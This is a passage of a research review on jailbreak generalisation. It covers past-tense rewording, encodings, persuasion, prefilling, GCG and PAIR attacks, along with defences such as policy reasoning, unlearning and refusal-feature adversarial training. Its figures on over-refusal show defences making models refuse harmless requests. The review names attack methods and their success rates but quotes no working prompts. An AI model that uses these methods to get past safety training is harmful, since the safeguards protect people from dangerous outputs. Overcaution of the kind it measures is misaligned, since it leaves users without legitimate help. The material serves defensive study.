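Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to fix the problem in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned it on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with the same one-line refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They mixed the same 394 refusals with varying numbers of ordinary conversations, from roughly 900 to 19,000. They measured over-refusal with 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

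| Refusals as a share of training data | Past-tense ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The gap was easy to close, but the first model to reach 0% attack success also refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve this trade-off, which seems plausible. However, their over-refusal test used the benchmark's harmless requests without putting them in the past tense, so it could easily miss a model that had begun to refuse innocent questions about history.

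### Why would refusals cross languages but not tenses?

The study builds on Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation, which is that a model's general abilities extend further than its safety training. Their clearest example was Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of their test requests in Base64. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mostly because it couldn't read them. GPT-4's greater ability had made it more vulnerable to this attack, and Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

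Safety training data surely contains plenty of past-tense English, but few harmful requests in the past tense. The training can therefore leave gaps even in everyday language, where a developer is less likely to look for them than in an unusual encoding.

Earlier studies found that refusals learned in English carry over to other languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion hypothesise that this happens because models trained mainly on English seem to map other languages onto similar internal representations. They suggest that past and present tense, by contrast, need distinct representations because the difference between them is part of the meaning. A refusal learned for one tense may therefore not apply to the other, so training has to include both.

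The hypothesis fits the study's fine-tuning result, but so does the simpler explanation that the safety data lacked past-tense examples. The study cites other work on how models represent languages but did not examine how they represent tense. A model also has to tell French from English, if only to reply in the right language. The hypothesis therefore depends on whether a change of tense alters the particular features that trigger a refusal, which the study did not test.

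### How later models fare

In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) tested three leading models of late 2025: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 60 prompts about harms relevant to Nigeria, each in English and Hausa and with several time framings. Each model replied once to each version, and another model judged the replies. Across the three models and both languages, 60.0% of present-tense prompts drew an unsafe reply, compared with 84.4% in the past tense and 42.8% in the future tense.

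The present-tense figure is very high, probably because some of the requests were mild, such as how to cheat in an exam. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a vendor's test of 15 models, reports an ASR of only 2.19% for single-message attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. Said and Sani's rates are therefore weak evidence about severe harms. The difference between tenses is more informative, and all three models did worse on past-tense requests than on present-tense ones. In English, GPT-5.1's share of safe replies fell from 61.7% in the present tense to 16.7% in the past tense.

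These models were more cautious with future-tense prompts than with present-tense ones, whereas in the 2024 study, rewording requests in the future tense made attacks more successful. One possible reason is that Said and Sani's present-tense prompts were already questions, at least in the example they give. This supports the suspicion that some of the attacks' success in the earlier study came from turning commands into questions.

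Their results also complicate the claim about languages. GPT-5.1 gave safe replies to 61.7% of present-tense prompts in English but 30.0% in Hausa, while Claude Opus 4.5 was slightly safer in Hausa. Perhaps Hausa overlaps less with English inside GPT-5.1 than better-represented languages do. But the hypothesis can't predict which languages refusal training will cover until someone measures that overlap.

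Measured attack success also depends heavily on how replies are judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks in languages with little training data on three open models. The mean attack success rate was 96.0% when they judged replies by keywords, but 2.7% when they used a language model with stricter instructions. Keyword matching can count a useless reply as a success if it lacks the usual phrases of refusal, so some reported gaps between languages may be mostly artefacts.

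There is limited evidence on whether rewording a harmful request in the past tense still works in 2026. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) reports that it still helps attackers get past the safeguards of image generators, but the success rates in the paper's abstract don't match those in its tables.

Franco (2026) tested other kinds of rewording on a much larger scale in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, trying 7,826 harmful requests on three Anthropic models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1). Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Fixed methods of disguising a request, including encodings and role-play templates, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5 (Franco did not try them on Fable 5.1). In a different test in 2023, Claude v1.3 gave harmful answers to 38% of requests encoded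 in Base64.

Persuasion attacks were harder to stop. In these attacks, another model rewrites the request once with a persuasive framing, such as an appeal to authority, without seeing any replies from the target. The attacks succeeded on 3.00% of requests to Opus 4.8, 0.42% to Fable 5 and 7.63% to Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Franco used a different attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase. The three models are complete commercial systems, so these rates can't be used to work out how much protection comes from refusal training.

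### Training a model to reason about a policy

A model might handle unfamiliar wordings better if it worked out why a request is harmful before answering. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to train this. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before its answer, and trains it to be helpful without using any safety data. It then gives the model safety prompts along with the relevant policy text, and collects replies whose reasoning refers to the policy. Next, it removes the policy text from the prompts and trains the model on these prompts and the collected replies, so that the model learns to recall the policy by itself. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning to reward good use of the policy, as scored by another model that is given the policy text.

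Putting the whole policy into every prompt would be simpler, but *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) points out that this makes prompts long and slow to process, and that the model may miss the relevant instruction.

OpenAI used this training for its o-series models and reports "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios". The past-tense results for two early o-series models are hard to reconcile with a strong reading of this claim, since the ASRs of 84% for o1-mini and 78% for o1-preview are close to GPT-4o's. However, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the o1 models' answers were often less specific and less useful to an attacker. They also found that in successful attacks, the summary of the model's reasoning tended to acknowledge that the request might be harmful, but the model answered anyway because the question was about history.

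Open models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can control what goes into training. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, trained base versions of Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 5,000 plainly worded harmful requests and 30,000 harmless ones. One version of each model learned to refuse directly. The other learned to reason step by step, score the safety of its own reasoning, and base its answer on that score. Its guidelines covered how to reason but included no detailed policy on what to forbid. Neither version was trained on jailbreaks, so all the attacks below were held out. ASRs are again in per cent.

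| Attack | 8B, direct refusal | 8B, reasoning | 70B, direct refusal | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play templates | 45.5 | 4 | 70 | 4 |
| Cipher prompts | 58 | 0 | 94.5 | 0 |
| Past tense | 50 | 17 | 40 | 19 |
| Persuasion | 92 | 44 | 72 | 38 |
| Repeated rewriting by another model | 96 | 68 | 94 | 58 |

Reasoning clearly transferred better, but how much better depended on the attack. It nearly eliminated successful attacks that used ciphers or role-play templates, which look suspicious on reflection. Persuasion and rewriting can make requests seem legitimate even on reflection, and the ASR for these attacks stayed between 38% and 68%. The past-tense rates come from one reply per prompt, so they would probably be higher under the 2024 study's 20-attempt rule.

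Training on more refusals did not make up for the lack of reasoning. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of harmful requests in the training data from 800 to 5,000, the attack success rate against the 8-billion-parameter refusal model fell from 66% to 50% for past-tense requests but rose from 31.5% to 45.5% for role-play templates. The amount of harmless data grew even faster, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra refusals.

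Their explanation is that direct refusal is so easy to learn that models rely on superficial shortcuts. In the refusal-trained models, the internal states for reworded harmful requests were mixed with those for harmless ones. They also argue that these models already had the necessary knowledge, because the ASR fell sharply when they sampled many replies and counted a request as safe if any reply was safe. This second argument is weak because a model that refused at random one time in ten would almost always refuse at least once in 64 tries, whether or not it understood the request.

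The answer also has to depend on the reasoning. In a smaller experiment with the 8-billion-parameter model, reasoning alone left the ASR on role-play templates at 30%, barely below the 31.5% for direct refusal. Adding self-assessment lowered it to 11%, and making the answer depend explicitly on the safety score lowered it further to 4.5%. Without that explicit dependence, the model sometimes gave its reasoning the worst safety score and then answered anyway. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cites a similar finding in other reasoning models, whose internal signs of refusal stayed strong through most of the reasoning and dropped sharply just before the answer.

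Other results agree, though they come with less detail about the attacks. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), two open models trained on policy reasoning, without jailbreak examples, gave safe replies to 94% and 95% of jailbreak prompts. Training on a second version of the data gave similar safety but more over-refusal, which the paper links to incomplete, surface-level reasoning about the policy. Cisco found that the multi-turn attack success rate for Grok 4.1 Fast, a commercial model, was about 45 percentage points lower with reasoning mode on.

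### From one closed gap to all of them

The fine-tuning experiment tested new questions under the same attack, so it doesn't support the conclusion that developers can close every gap by adding the right examples. To support that, an experiment would need to show that training on some attack families also lowers the ASR on a family left out of training, and ideally that the ASR falls further as the number of training families grows.

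The older cases suggest that refusal training carries over poorly. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack they tried on it failed. Yet at least one of their 28 attacks succeeded for each of their 32 main test prompts. The model had also become overcautious, refusing even a harmless request inside the role-play templates. GPT-4o shows much the same pattern. Optimised suffixes that worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo worked on only 1% of requests to GPT-4o, but rewording requests in the past tense worked on 65% with the same judge.

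Franco's results support patching, since fixed disguises that once worked well now almost always fail. However, a fixed template is easier to patch than persuasion, which has no fixed form. Attackers can also combine techniques. In tests by Wei and colleagues on GPT-4, one combination of simple techniques worked on 94% of prompts, though none of the techniques worked on more than half of them alone. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs and 120 triples, and patching them one at a time risks adding some over-refusal with each patch.

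Policy reasoning avoids part of this problem because it lowers the ASR on attacks absent from the training data, but it still benefits from knowledge of the attack. Wang and colleagues found that repeated rewriting had succeeded mostly through invented roles and scenarios, so they added a guideline about these to the prompt. The ASR on the larger reasoning model then fell from 58% to 4%, although the attack was no longer held out.

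Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that rejecting harmful outputs may be easier than anticipating every harmful input. One comparison by Wang and colleagues supports this idea. Using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Wang and colleagues compared their reasoning method with circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's internal states on harmful text. Attacks that reworded requests in the past tense had a success rate of 21% against the original model, 6% with reasoning and 2% with circuit breakers. For persuasion attacks, the rates were 32%, 26% and 4%. Their helpfulness tests covered coding, mathematics and tool use, so they don't show how many harmless requests each method refused.

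## Does unlearning plain harmful answers stop jailbreaks the model never saw?

Unlearning plain harmful answers stopped most unseen jailbreaks in the main experiment on this question. Zhang and colleagues made models unlearn harmful answers to 100 plainly worded questions, then asked them 100 other harmful questions using jailbreaks absent from the unlearning data. Attacks that usually worked after refusal training rarely worked after unlearning. They call this a "ripple effect", because a model that unlearns the steps for theft may also lose the steps for making a bomb. But one attack still worked about a quarter of the time, and simpler unlearning methods did much worse in a later test by another team.

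### The ripple-effect experiment

*Safe Unlearning* has two versions with different experiments. In the 2024 version, Zhang, Yang and colleagues attacked older models with a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Zhang and colleagues' May 2025 revision used newer models and included attacks that adapt to the target model.

In the revised version, the training and test questions came from the same benchmark, HarmBench, and training took about two hours on three data-centre GPUs. There were six attack conditions, including these five:

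- Ten hand-written templates. Four used role-play, two told the model to enter an unrestricted mode, two restricted its wording or hid the request in a harmless task, and two broke the request into pieces.
- GCG, which uses the model's gradients to search for a suffix.
- AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak prompts over many generations.
- PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's replies.
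- Prefilling, which fixes the opening words of the reply.

For comparison, they trained the same models only to imitate refusals. In the first version of the paper, this training was Safe Unlearning without the term that suppresses harmful answers. Both methods taught the models to refuse, so the suppression term should account for any difference in results. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) for Mistral-7B on the held-out questions.

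| Attack | Refusal training | Safe Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 77% | 4% |
| GCG | 84% | 5% |
| PAIR | 65% | 26% |
| Prefilling | 85% | 0% |

With 100 test questions, a measured rate of 5% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The judge was also wrong about 5.5% of the time, so the differences between 0%, 4% and 5% mean little. The drop from around 80% is far too large for either problem to explain.

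The difference between refusal training and Safe Unlearning is clearest in prefilling attacks, where the attacker supplies the first few words of the model's reply. Refusal training mostly teaches a model how to begin its reply, so it helps less when the beginning is already written. Safe Unlearning lowers the probability of the whole harmful answer, so the model is unlikely to continue it even when given the first few words.

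PAIR was the strongest attack on the unlearned model. The four Safe Unlearning figures average just under 9%, which doesn't show this weakness. PAIR may have been the strongest because it can change what the request asks for as well as how it is worded. If the rewritten request calls for a story or a general discussion, the answer may look very different from the ones the model unlearned.

The experiment combined held-out questions with held-out attacks, but the attacks were held out only from unlearning. Developers had already given some of these models safety training, which may have included jailbreaks. The experiment also didn't test attacks redesigned to defeat suppression, or models with altered weights. Zhang and colleagues set the sampling temperature to 0, so each prompt produced essentially one fixed reply, whereas a real attacker could often ask again and get a different one.

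### More attacks and larger models

Zhang and colleagues ran two more attacks on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. GPTFuzzer automatically mutates existing jailbreak templates, and DRA disguises the request and gets the model to reconstruct it. They also repeated part of the main experiment on three sizes of Qwen2.5, another family of open models. ASRs are in per cent.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Refusal training | Safe Unlearning |
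|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPTFuzzer | 39 | 48 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DRA | 75 | 81 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTFuzzer | 84 | 22 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | DRA | 76 | 73 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Templates | 45.5 | 40.1 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GCG | 65 | 63 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Prefilling | 75 | 76 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Templates | 43.5 | 22.7 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GCG | 59 | 64 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Prefilling | 86 | 89 | 0 |
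| Qwen2.5-32B | Templates | 42.7 | 22.9 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | GCG | 53 | 62 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Prefilling | 90 | 91 | 0 |

Refusal training helped against templates, at least in the larger models, but did almost nothing against GCG or prefilling at any size. Safe Unlearning worked about equally well from 3 to 32 billion parameters, and general ability barely changed. The largest loss on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, was half a percentage point. This is encouraging, but the Qwen runs left out PAIR, the attack that worked best on Mistral, so they don't show whether larger models resist it. They are also weak evidence about frontier models, which are far more capable.

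Zhang and colleagues also tested RMU and circuit breakers. Circuit breakers and Safe Unlearning both prevented harmful answers on four sample prompts that drew harmful replies from refusal-trained models, though three of the circuit-breaker replies were nonsense.

### A low rate per attempt can still expose many questions

The first version of the paper includes a stricter measure. Zhang and colleagues asked each test question plainly and with each of 20 jailbreak prompts, then counted the questions that drew a harmful answer at least once. The table shows both measures for 100 held-out questions, in per cent. "Attempts" is the usual ASR over all the jailbreak prompts, and "questions" is the share of questions that drew at least one harmful answer.

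| Training | Vicuna-7B, attempts | Vicuna-7B, questions | Mistral-7B, attempts | Mistral-7B, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 100 | 79.8 | 100 |
| Refusal training | 68.6 | 100 | 38.5 | 100 |
| DPO | 11.9 | 87 | 14.5 | 88 |
| Gradient ascent with a floor | 6.1 | 55 | 11.3 | 77 |
| Safe Unlearning | 4.4 | 45 | 6.9 | 70 |

For Vicuna-7B, an ASR of 4.4% means 88 harmful replies in 2,000 attempts. Those replies were spread over 45 different questions, about two for each. An attacker needs only one success and can try 20 public templates with little effort, so the number of questions that drew a harmful reply better reflects the model's protection against an attacker than the ASR does.

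The 45% figure probably overstates the danger. Zhang and colleagues found that many of the flagged replies merely agreed to help without describing any harmful action. The judge may also have made mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 2% of safe replies, about 35% of questions that received only safe replies would still be flagged at least once in 21 tries. The true share of questions that draw a harmful answer could therefore be well below 45%, but these data can't show how far below.

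In the first version, the training questions came from AdvBench and the test questions from two other sources, so the main finding doesn't depend on splitting a single benchmark in half. When Zhang and colleagues cut the training set to 20 harmful questions, Vicuna's ASR on the held-out questions was still only 7.7%. By comparison, Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose developers had used about 100,000 safety examples, had an ASR of 38.0%, or 21.9% with an added safety prompt.

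The choice of loss function matters less than whether it suppresses harmful answers at all. DPO and gradient ascent with a floor both did far better than refusal training. But stronger suppression did not always help. On Vicuna, gradient ascent with a floor had a slightly higher ASR than Safe Unlearning, even though it raised the perplexity of held-out harmful answers to about 860 million, compared with 110,000 for Safe Unlearning. Once the model is very unlikely to write the sample answers, perplexity is a poor guide to which other harmful answers it might still write.

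### What it cost, and where it failed

The clearest drawback was over-refusal. In the revised version, Safe Unlearning raised the share of harmless XSTest requests that Llama-3.1-8B refused from 4.0% to 29.6% (10 to 74 of 250), which would hardly be acceptable in a commercial chat service.

In the first version, refusal training alone raised over-refusal on Vicuna from 8.0% to 30.0%, while Safe Unlearning raised it to 24.0%. Mistral showed the same pattern, so suppressing harmful answers may not be the cause of over-refusal. The refusal-trained models also remained easy to jailbreak despite refusing more harmless requests, so the ripple effect cannot be explained simply by unlearned models refusing anything suspicious. A retain set with more borderline requests might reduce over-refusal, but Zhang and colleagues left this to later work.

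Unlearning did little damage to closely related harmless knowledge. The models still answered 97% to 99% of the harmless questions that GPT-4o wrote on topics related to the harmful answers. These questions were fairly easy, judging from the two examples that Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o. One paired a guide to spreading malware with a question about how to test and distribute a program, and the other paired a guide to insider trading with a question about what a VPN is for. A harder test would cover knowledge that harmful and harmless answers share. Zhang and colleagues raise this problem in the first version of their paper, with the example of nitroglycerin, which is both an explosive and a heart medicine.

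The results for XSTest and for these related questions are compatible because only the XSTest requests sound harmful, although they are harmless. The damage therefore seems to depend more on how a request is worded than on the knowledge needed to answer it.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the limits of the ripple effect with 240 questions from AIR-Bench, a safety test based on regulations and company policies. The failures fell mainly into three groups:

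- Dispersed knowledge, as in the persuasive article denying an atrocity, where harmful answers have little in common.
- Implicit harm, where the request or the answer doesn't look harmful on the surface.
- Policy-dependent requests, which are harmful only under a particular set of rules.

In all three groups, a new harmful answer may have little recognisably harmful content in common with the answers in the forget set. This fits the explanation that the effect spreads through features common to many harmful answers, such as steps and stock phrases. A developer therefore can't make a model unlearn answers about a few crimes and expect it to follow an entire usage policy.

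The result also depends on the mix of attacks. Safe Unlearning did worse on the broad mix that Wang and colleagues assembled to test their own method, JPU.

### SafeLLM and the search for harmful weights

Safe Unlearning can change any weight in the model. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLLM*, tried to change only the weights most responsible for harmful words. Their method has three stages:

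1. A scorer rates the model's reply by combining an external classifier's estimate of harm, $P_{\text{toxic}}$, with the model's own, $P_{\text{LLM}}$. The score is $\alpha P_{\text{toxic}} + (1-\alpha) P_{\text{LLM}}$, and the method continues only if it exceeds a threshold.
2. The method identifies the token most responsible for the harm. It then switches off the MLP layers one at a time to find those that contribute most to that token's probability.
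3. It changes the output weights of those layers to suppress the token, while limiting the effect on harmless text.

The last stage is an optimisation problem with an exact solution. Let $W$ be a layer's output weights and $\Delta$ the change to them. The columns of $K_s$ are the inputs to $W$ that lead to the harmful token, $V_m$ holds the outputs that these inputs should produce after the change, and $K_c$ holds inputs from harmless text. The problem is

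$$\min_{\Delta} \big\|(W + \Delta)K_s - V_m\big\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\Delta K_c\|_F \le \theta\,\|K_c\|_F$$

The double bars with the subscript $F$ measure the overall size of a matrix. The constraint caps how far the layer's output on harmless text can move, and $\theta$ sets the cap. With $E = V_m - WK_s$, the solution is

$$\Delta = E K_s^{\top}\big(K_s K_s^{\top} + \lambda K_c K_c^{\top}\big)^{-1}$$

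where a tighter cap corresponds to a larger $\lambda$.

Li and colleagues trained on AdvBench without jailbreak prompts. They tested on 350 harmful questions from two other sources, using 15 jailbreak prompts from GCG, PAIR, a random search and a public collection. Across three models of 6 or 7 billion parameters, jailbreaks on these questions succeeded in 72.0% to 90.0% of attempts before any defence, 34.6% to 71.5% after refusal training, and 5.7% to 7.9% after unlearning with SafeLLM.

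These results look much like the ripple effect, and they again cover held-out questions and held-out attacks. But Li and colleagues generated the jailbreak prompts once and reused them across questions, so the test provides less evidence about attackers who adapt to the defended model. They also call the forgetting "irreversible" without testing whether further training would bring the harmful answers back.

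The precise targeting made little difference to how often jailbreaks succeeded. On the same held-out questions, the success rate was 7.3% to 8.7% after Eraser, 6.7% to 7.4% after Safe Unlearning and 6.1% to 8.4% after Constrained Knowledge Unlearning. According to the paper's text, SafeLLM always had the lowest rate, but the paper's table shows a lower rate for Safe Unlearning on one test of Llama-2 and for Constrained Knowledge Unlearning on one test of Vicuna.

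Raising $\theta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the success rate of jailbreaks on Vicuna from 18.4% to 1.3%, but it also lowered the model's win rate on a test of ordinary instructions from 66.6% to 45.8%. An intermediate value chosen to suit the data gave a jailbreak success rate of 2.2% with no loss on that test. Li and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, the main drawback that Zhang and colleagues found, so they may have missed it.

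The baseline for Llama-2-7B-Chat is also odd. Li and colleagues report that, before any defence, the model gave harmful answers to 37.0% of plain training questions and 76.0% of jailbroken ones. Zhang and colleagues measured 0% and 30.3% for the same model on questions from the same source, and 37.0% and 76.7% for Mistral-7B. A mislabelled model would explain the similarity, but the papers don't settle whether that happened, so the Llama-2 results are weak evidence about that model until someone resolves the question.

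### Constrained changes to the weights

Shankar and colleagues cite another method that combines unlearning with jailbreak defence. *Machine Unlearning Meets Adversarial Robustness via Constrained Interventions on LLMs* (Rezkellah and Dakhmouche, 2025) reports refusal rates for it of 100% on Llama-3.1-8B, 97.4% on Gemma-2B and 26.7% on Mistral-7B, but these rates measure something much narrower than the ripple effect.

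The method starts with a list of forbidden words or concepts, each represented by a vector $c_i$. For a jailbreak prompt $x$, it looks for the smallest change $\delta$ to a layer's weights that keeps the layer's output $o$ at least a distance $\varepsilon$ from every forbidden vector:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|o(x;\theta+\delta) - c_i\|_2 \ge \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } i$$

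$\theta$ is again the model's weights. An exact formula gives $\delta$ for a single forbidden vector. For several vectors, the algorithm repeatedly corrects the worst violation.

The defence seems to compute a new change for each jailbreak, because the prompt $x$ appears in the problem and the reported running times are 10 to 20 seconds per test case. If so, the defence has access to each attack before it responds, and the results are not evidence about jailbreaks the model never saw.

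The scoring is also narrow, because Rezkellah and Dakhmouche counted an attack as successful only if the model produced the exact forbidden word or sentence. By that measure, the method cut the attack success rate on HarmBench from 11.0% to 0% for Llama and from 30.0% to 5.88% for Mistral. But Mistral refused only 26.7% of the time, so many of its replies presumably neither refused nor used the forbidden wording. They could have been evasions, nonsense or harmful answers worded differently. With SmoothLLM, a defence that perturbs the prompt, Mistral refused 37.5% of the time.

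The method also suppressed the forbidden words only slightly, raising their perplexity by 8% to 59%. Safe Unlearning, by comparison, raised the perplexity of harmful answers by factors of tens of thousands or more. The two tests used different texts, but a gap that large suggests that the method left the model able to produce the forbidden material fairly easily.

### When unlearning stopped only the plain questions

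*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) provides the strongest evidence against expecting a ripple effect from any unlearning method. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues trained four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters to specialise in medicine while unlearning 40,000 harmful examples by gradient ascent, 400 times as many as Zhang and colleagues used. They reused Zhang and colleagues' 20 jailbreak prompts and judge, with harmful questions from the same two sources.

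None of the four models gave a harmful answer to a plain held-out question, but the results were much worse under jailbreaks. The table gives ASRs in per cent for one of the two question sets. Results for the other set were similar.

| Training | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | OLMo-2-1B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 | 18.1 | 14.2 | 29.2 |
| Medical training only | 48.6 | 60.3 | 39.2 | 45.9 |
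| With gradient ascent | 21.0 | 25.5 | 22.5 | 42.1 |
| With Eraser | 17.2 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 45.1 |
| With DPO | 6.7 | 3.5 | 20.8 | 28.6 |

On OLMo-2-7B, unlearning 40,000 harmful examples lowered the attack success rate by less than four points compared with medical training alone, leaving it well above the original model's. The unlearned model had a perfect score on plain questions, so a developer who tested only those would have missed its weakness to jailbreaks.

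Sasaki and colleagues did not test Safe Unlearning, so this isn't a direct replication. Their gradient-ascent baseline had no refusal loss, although a separate check replaced the reply with a fixed refusal when the model's predictions became close to random. Medical training also made three of the four models easier to jailbreak, so unlearning had to counteract that effect. Zhang and colleagues used general conversations instead, which may explain part of the gap. The same method can also give very different results on different models, as Eraser's range of 0.7% to 45.1% shows.

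Sasaki and colleagues blame the limits of the forget set. In a plot of one model's hidden states, jailbreak prompts moved harmful questions towards ordinary requests, where unlearning had changed less. Their own method, Exclusive Unlearning, therefore reverses the task. The developer specifies only what the model should keep, and training makes it forget everything else. The forget term uses text that the model generates itself:

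$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big] = \text{KL}\big[p_\theta \,\|\, p_u\big] - T\log V$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model's distribution over texts, $p_u$ is the distribution that makes every token equally likely, $T$ is the length of the text and $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. KL measures how far apart the two distributions are. Since $T \log V$ is fixed for a given length, lowering the left-hand side pushes the model towards random output, except where the retain set prevents this.

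This reduced the ASR to at most 0.3% on all four models, and medical ability stayed close to that of models given only medical training. But it also removed most of the models' other abilities. OLMo-2-7B went from solving 71% of school mathematics problems to solving 0.4%. This trade-off might suit a medical assistant, but not a general chatbot.

Even this drastic method did not remove the harmful abilities. When Sasaki and colleagues trained one of the resulting models on 400 everyday instructions, the attack success rate rose to about 40%.

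## Do different jailbreaks work the same way inside the model?

Different jailbreaks work in partly the same way. Jailbreaks that look nothing alike tend to weaken the same internal signal that a request is harmful, but each kind also has its own effects on the model. This matters because unlearning usually trains on harmful questions asked plainly, without a jailbreak. If every jailbreak reached its answer through the same parts of the model as a plain question, disabling those parts would block them all, including jailbreaks not yet invented. But if each kind used different parts, a defender would have to find and disable all of them, and blocking some kinds would be poor evidence that the defence would block others.

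### A common direction

Subtracting one hidden state from another gives a direction. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, used such directions to compare jailbreaks. They gave a model the same harmful requests with and without a jailbreak of type $j$, and recorded the hidden state at a middle layer once the model had read the last token of the request. The average difference is what they call a jailbreak vector:

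$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big(h(T_j(x)) - h(x)\big)$$

Here $D$ is a set of 282 requests, $T_j(x)$ is the request $x$ with the jailbreak applied, and $h$ is the hidden state. They built 12 to 14 of these vectors for each of four easily jailbroken chat models. The average cosine similarity between the vectors was 0.49 to 0.66, depending on the model. If each vector consisted of a part shared by all of them and a part entirely its own, the cosine similarity would equal the shared part's fraction of the squared length. Roughly half to two-thirds of the squared length would then be shared, and the rest would be specific to each jailbreak.

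Next, the researchers took jailbreak prompts that had worked and subtracted one vector from the hidden state at every token. Between 57% and 71% of the prompts still worked after they subtracted a random vector of the same length. At most 14% still worked after they subtracted a jailbreak vector, even though most of the prompts used a different type of jailbreak from the one that produced the vector. Subtracting the vector from GCG, a jailbreak whose suffixes look like gibberish, stopped every sampled attack in three of the models. Results were similar in three Llama models with stronger safety training, but each was tested on at most 50 attacks.

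Ball and colleagues suspected that the common part was a weaker signal of harm. They computed a harm direction by comparing harmful requests with similarly worded harmless ones, and found that successful jailbreaks moved hidden states away from it in most models. They then removed this direction from the jailbreak vectors and repeated the experiment. The table shows the percentage of attacks that still worked.

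| Model | Jailbreak vector | Same, without the harm direction | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 2 | 48 | 66 |
| Vicuna-7B | 2 | 40 | 57 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0 | 30 | 61 |
| MPT-7B | 5 | 7 | 71 |

In the two Vicuna models, most of the jailbreak vectors' ability to stop attacks, relative to a random vector, came from the harm direction. About half of it did in Qwen and almost none in MPT-7B, so the jailbreaks in MPT-7B must share something else. Jailbreaks that lowered the harm signal more weren't reliably more successful. For example, one role-play template worked on about 96% of requests to Qwen but lowered the signal comparatively little.

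I would be more convinced by the steering results if they came with a measure of over-refusal. -- 

Ball and colleagues showed that adding the harm direction makes these models refuse even harmless questions. Subtracting a jailbreak vector shifts them in much the same direction, so it could stop attacks by making the models more likely to refuse any request, however each attack worked. Subtracting the vectors also lowered Qwen's MMLU score by up to 16 percentage points, though the other models lost at most 5.

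### Training a model to refuse without its usual signal

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, ran a more precise test. Their "refusal feature", an idea they took from Arditi and colleagues, is the average hidden state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h(x)$$

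In three open models, successful attacks by GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and hand-written templates all shifted hidden states against this direction, far more than chance would explain. Yu and colleagues then reset only the component along $r$ to its usual value for plain harmful requests. This almost completely disabled all four attacks without reducing text quality.

So these attacks seem to work only when the refusal feature is weak, but the test doesn't show how each attack weakens it. The refusal feature is also nearly the same as Ball and colleagues' harm direction, so the two studies are less independent than they look.

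Yu and colleagues built a defence, ReFAT, on this finding. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests while removing the refusal feature from its hidden states in some of the training passes:

$$h' = h - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top} h$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. The model has to learn to recognise harm by other means. Training shifts the feature, so ReFAT recomputes it every four steps. Removing the feature stands in for a real attack, which saves the cost of searching for jailbreak prompts during training. The table compares ReFAT with refusal training on the same data, with attack success rates in per cent. In the last column, the attacker removes the refusal feature directly.

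| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Templates | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 50.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 |
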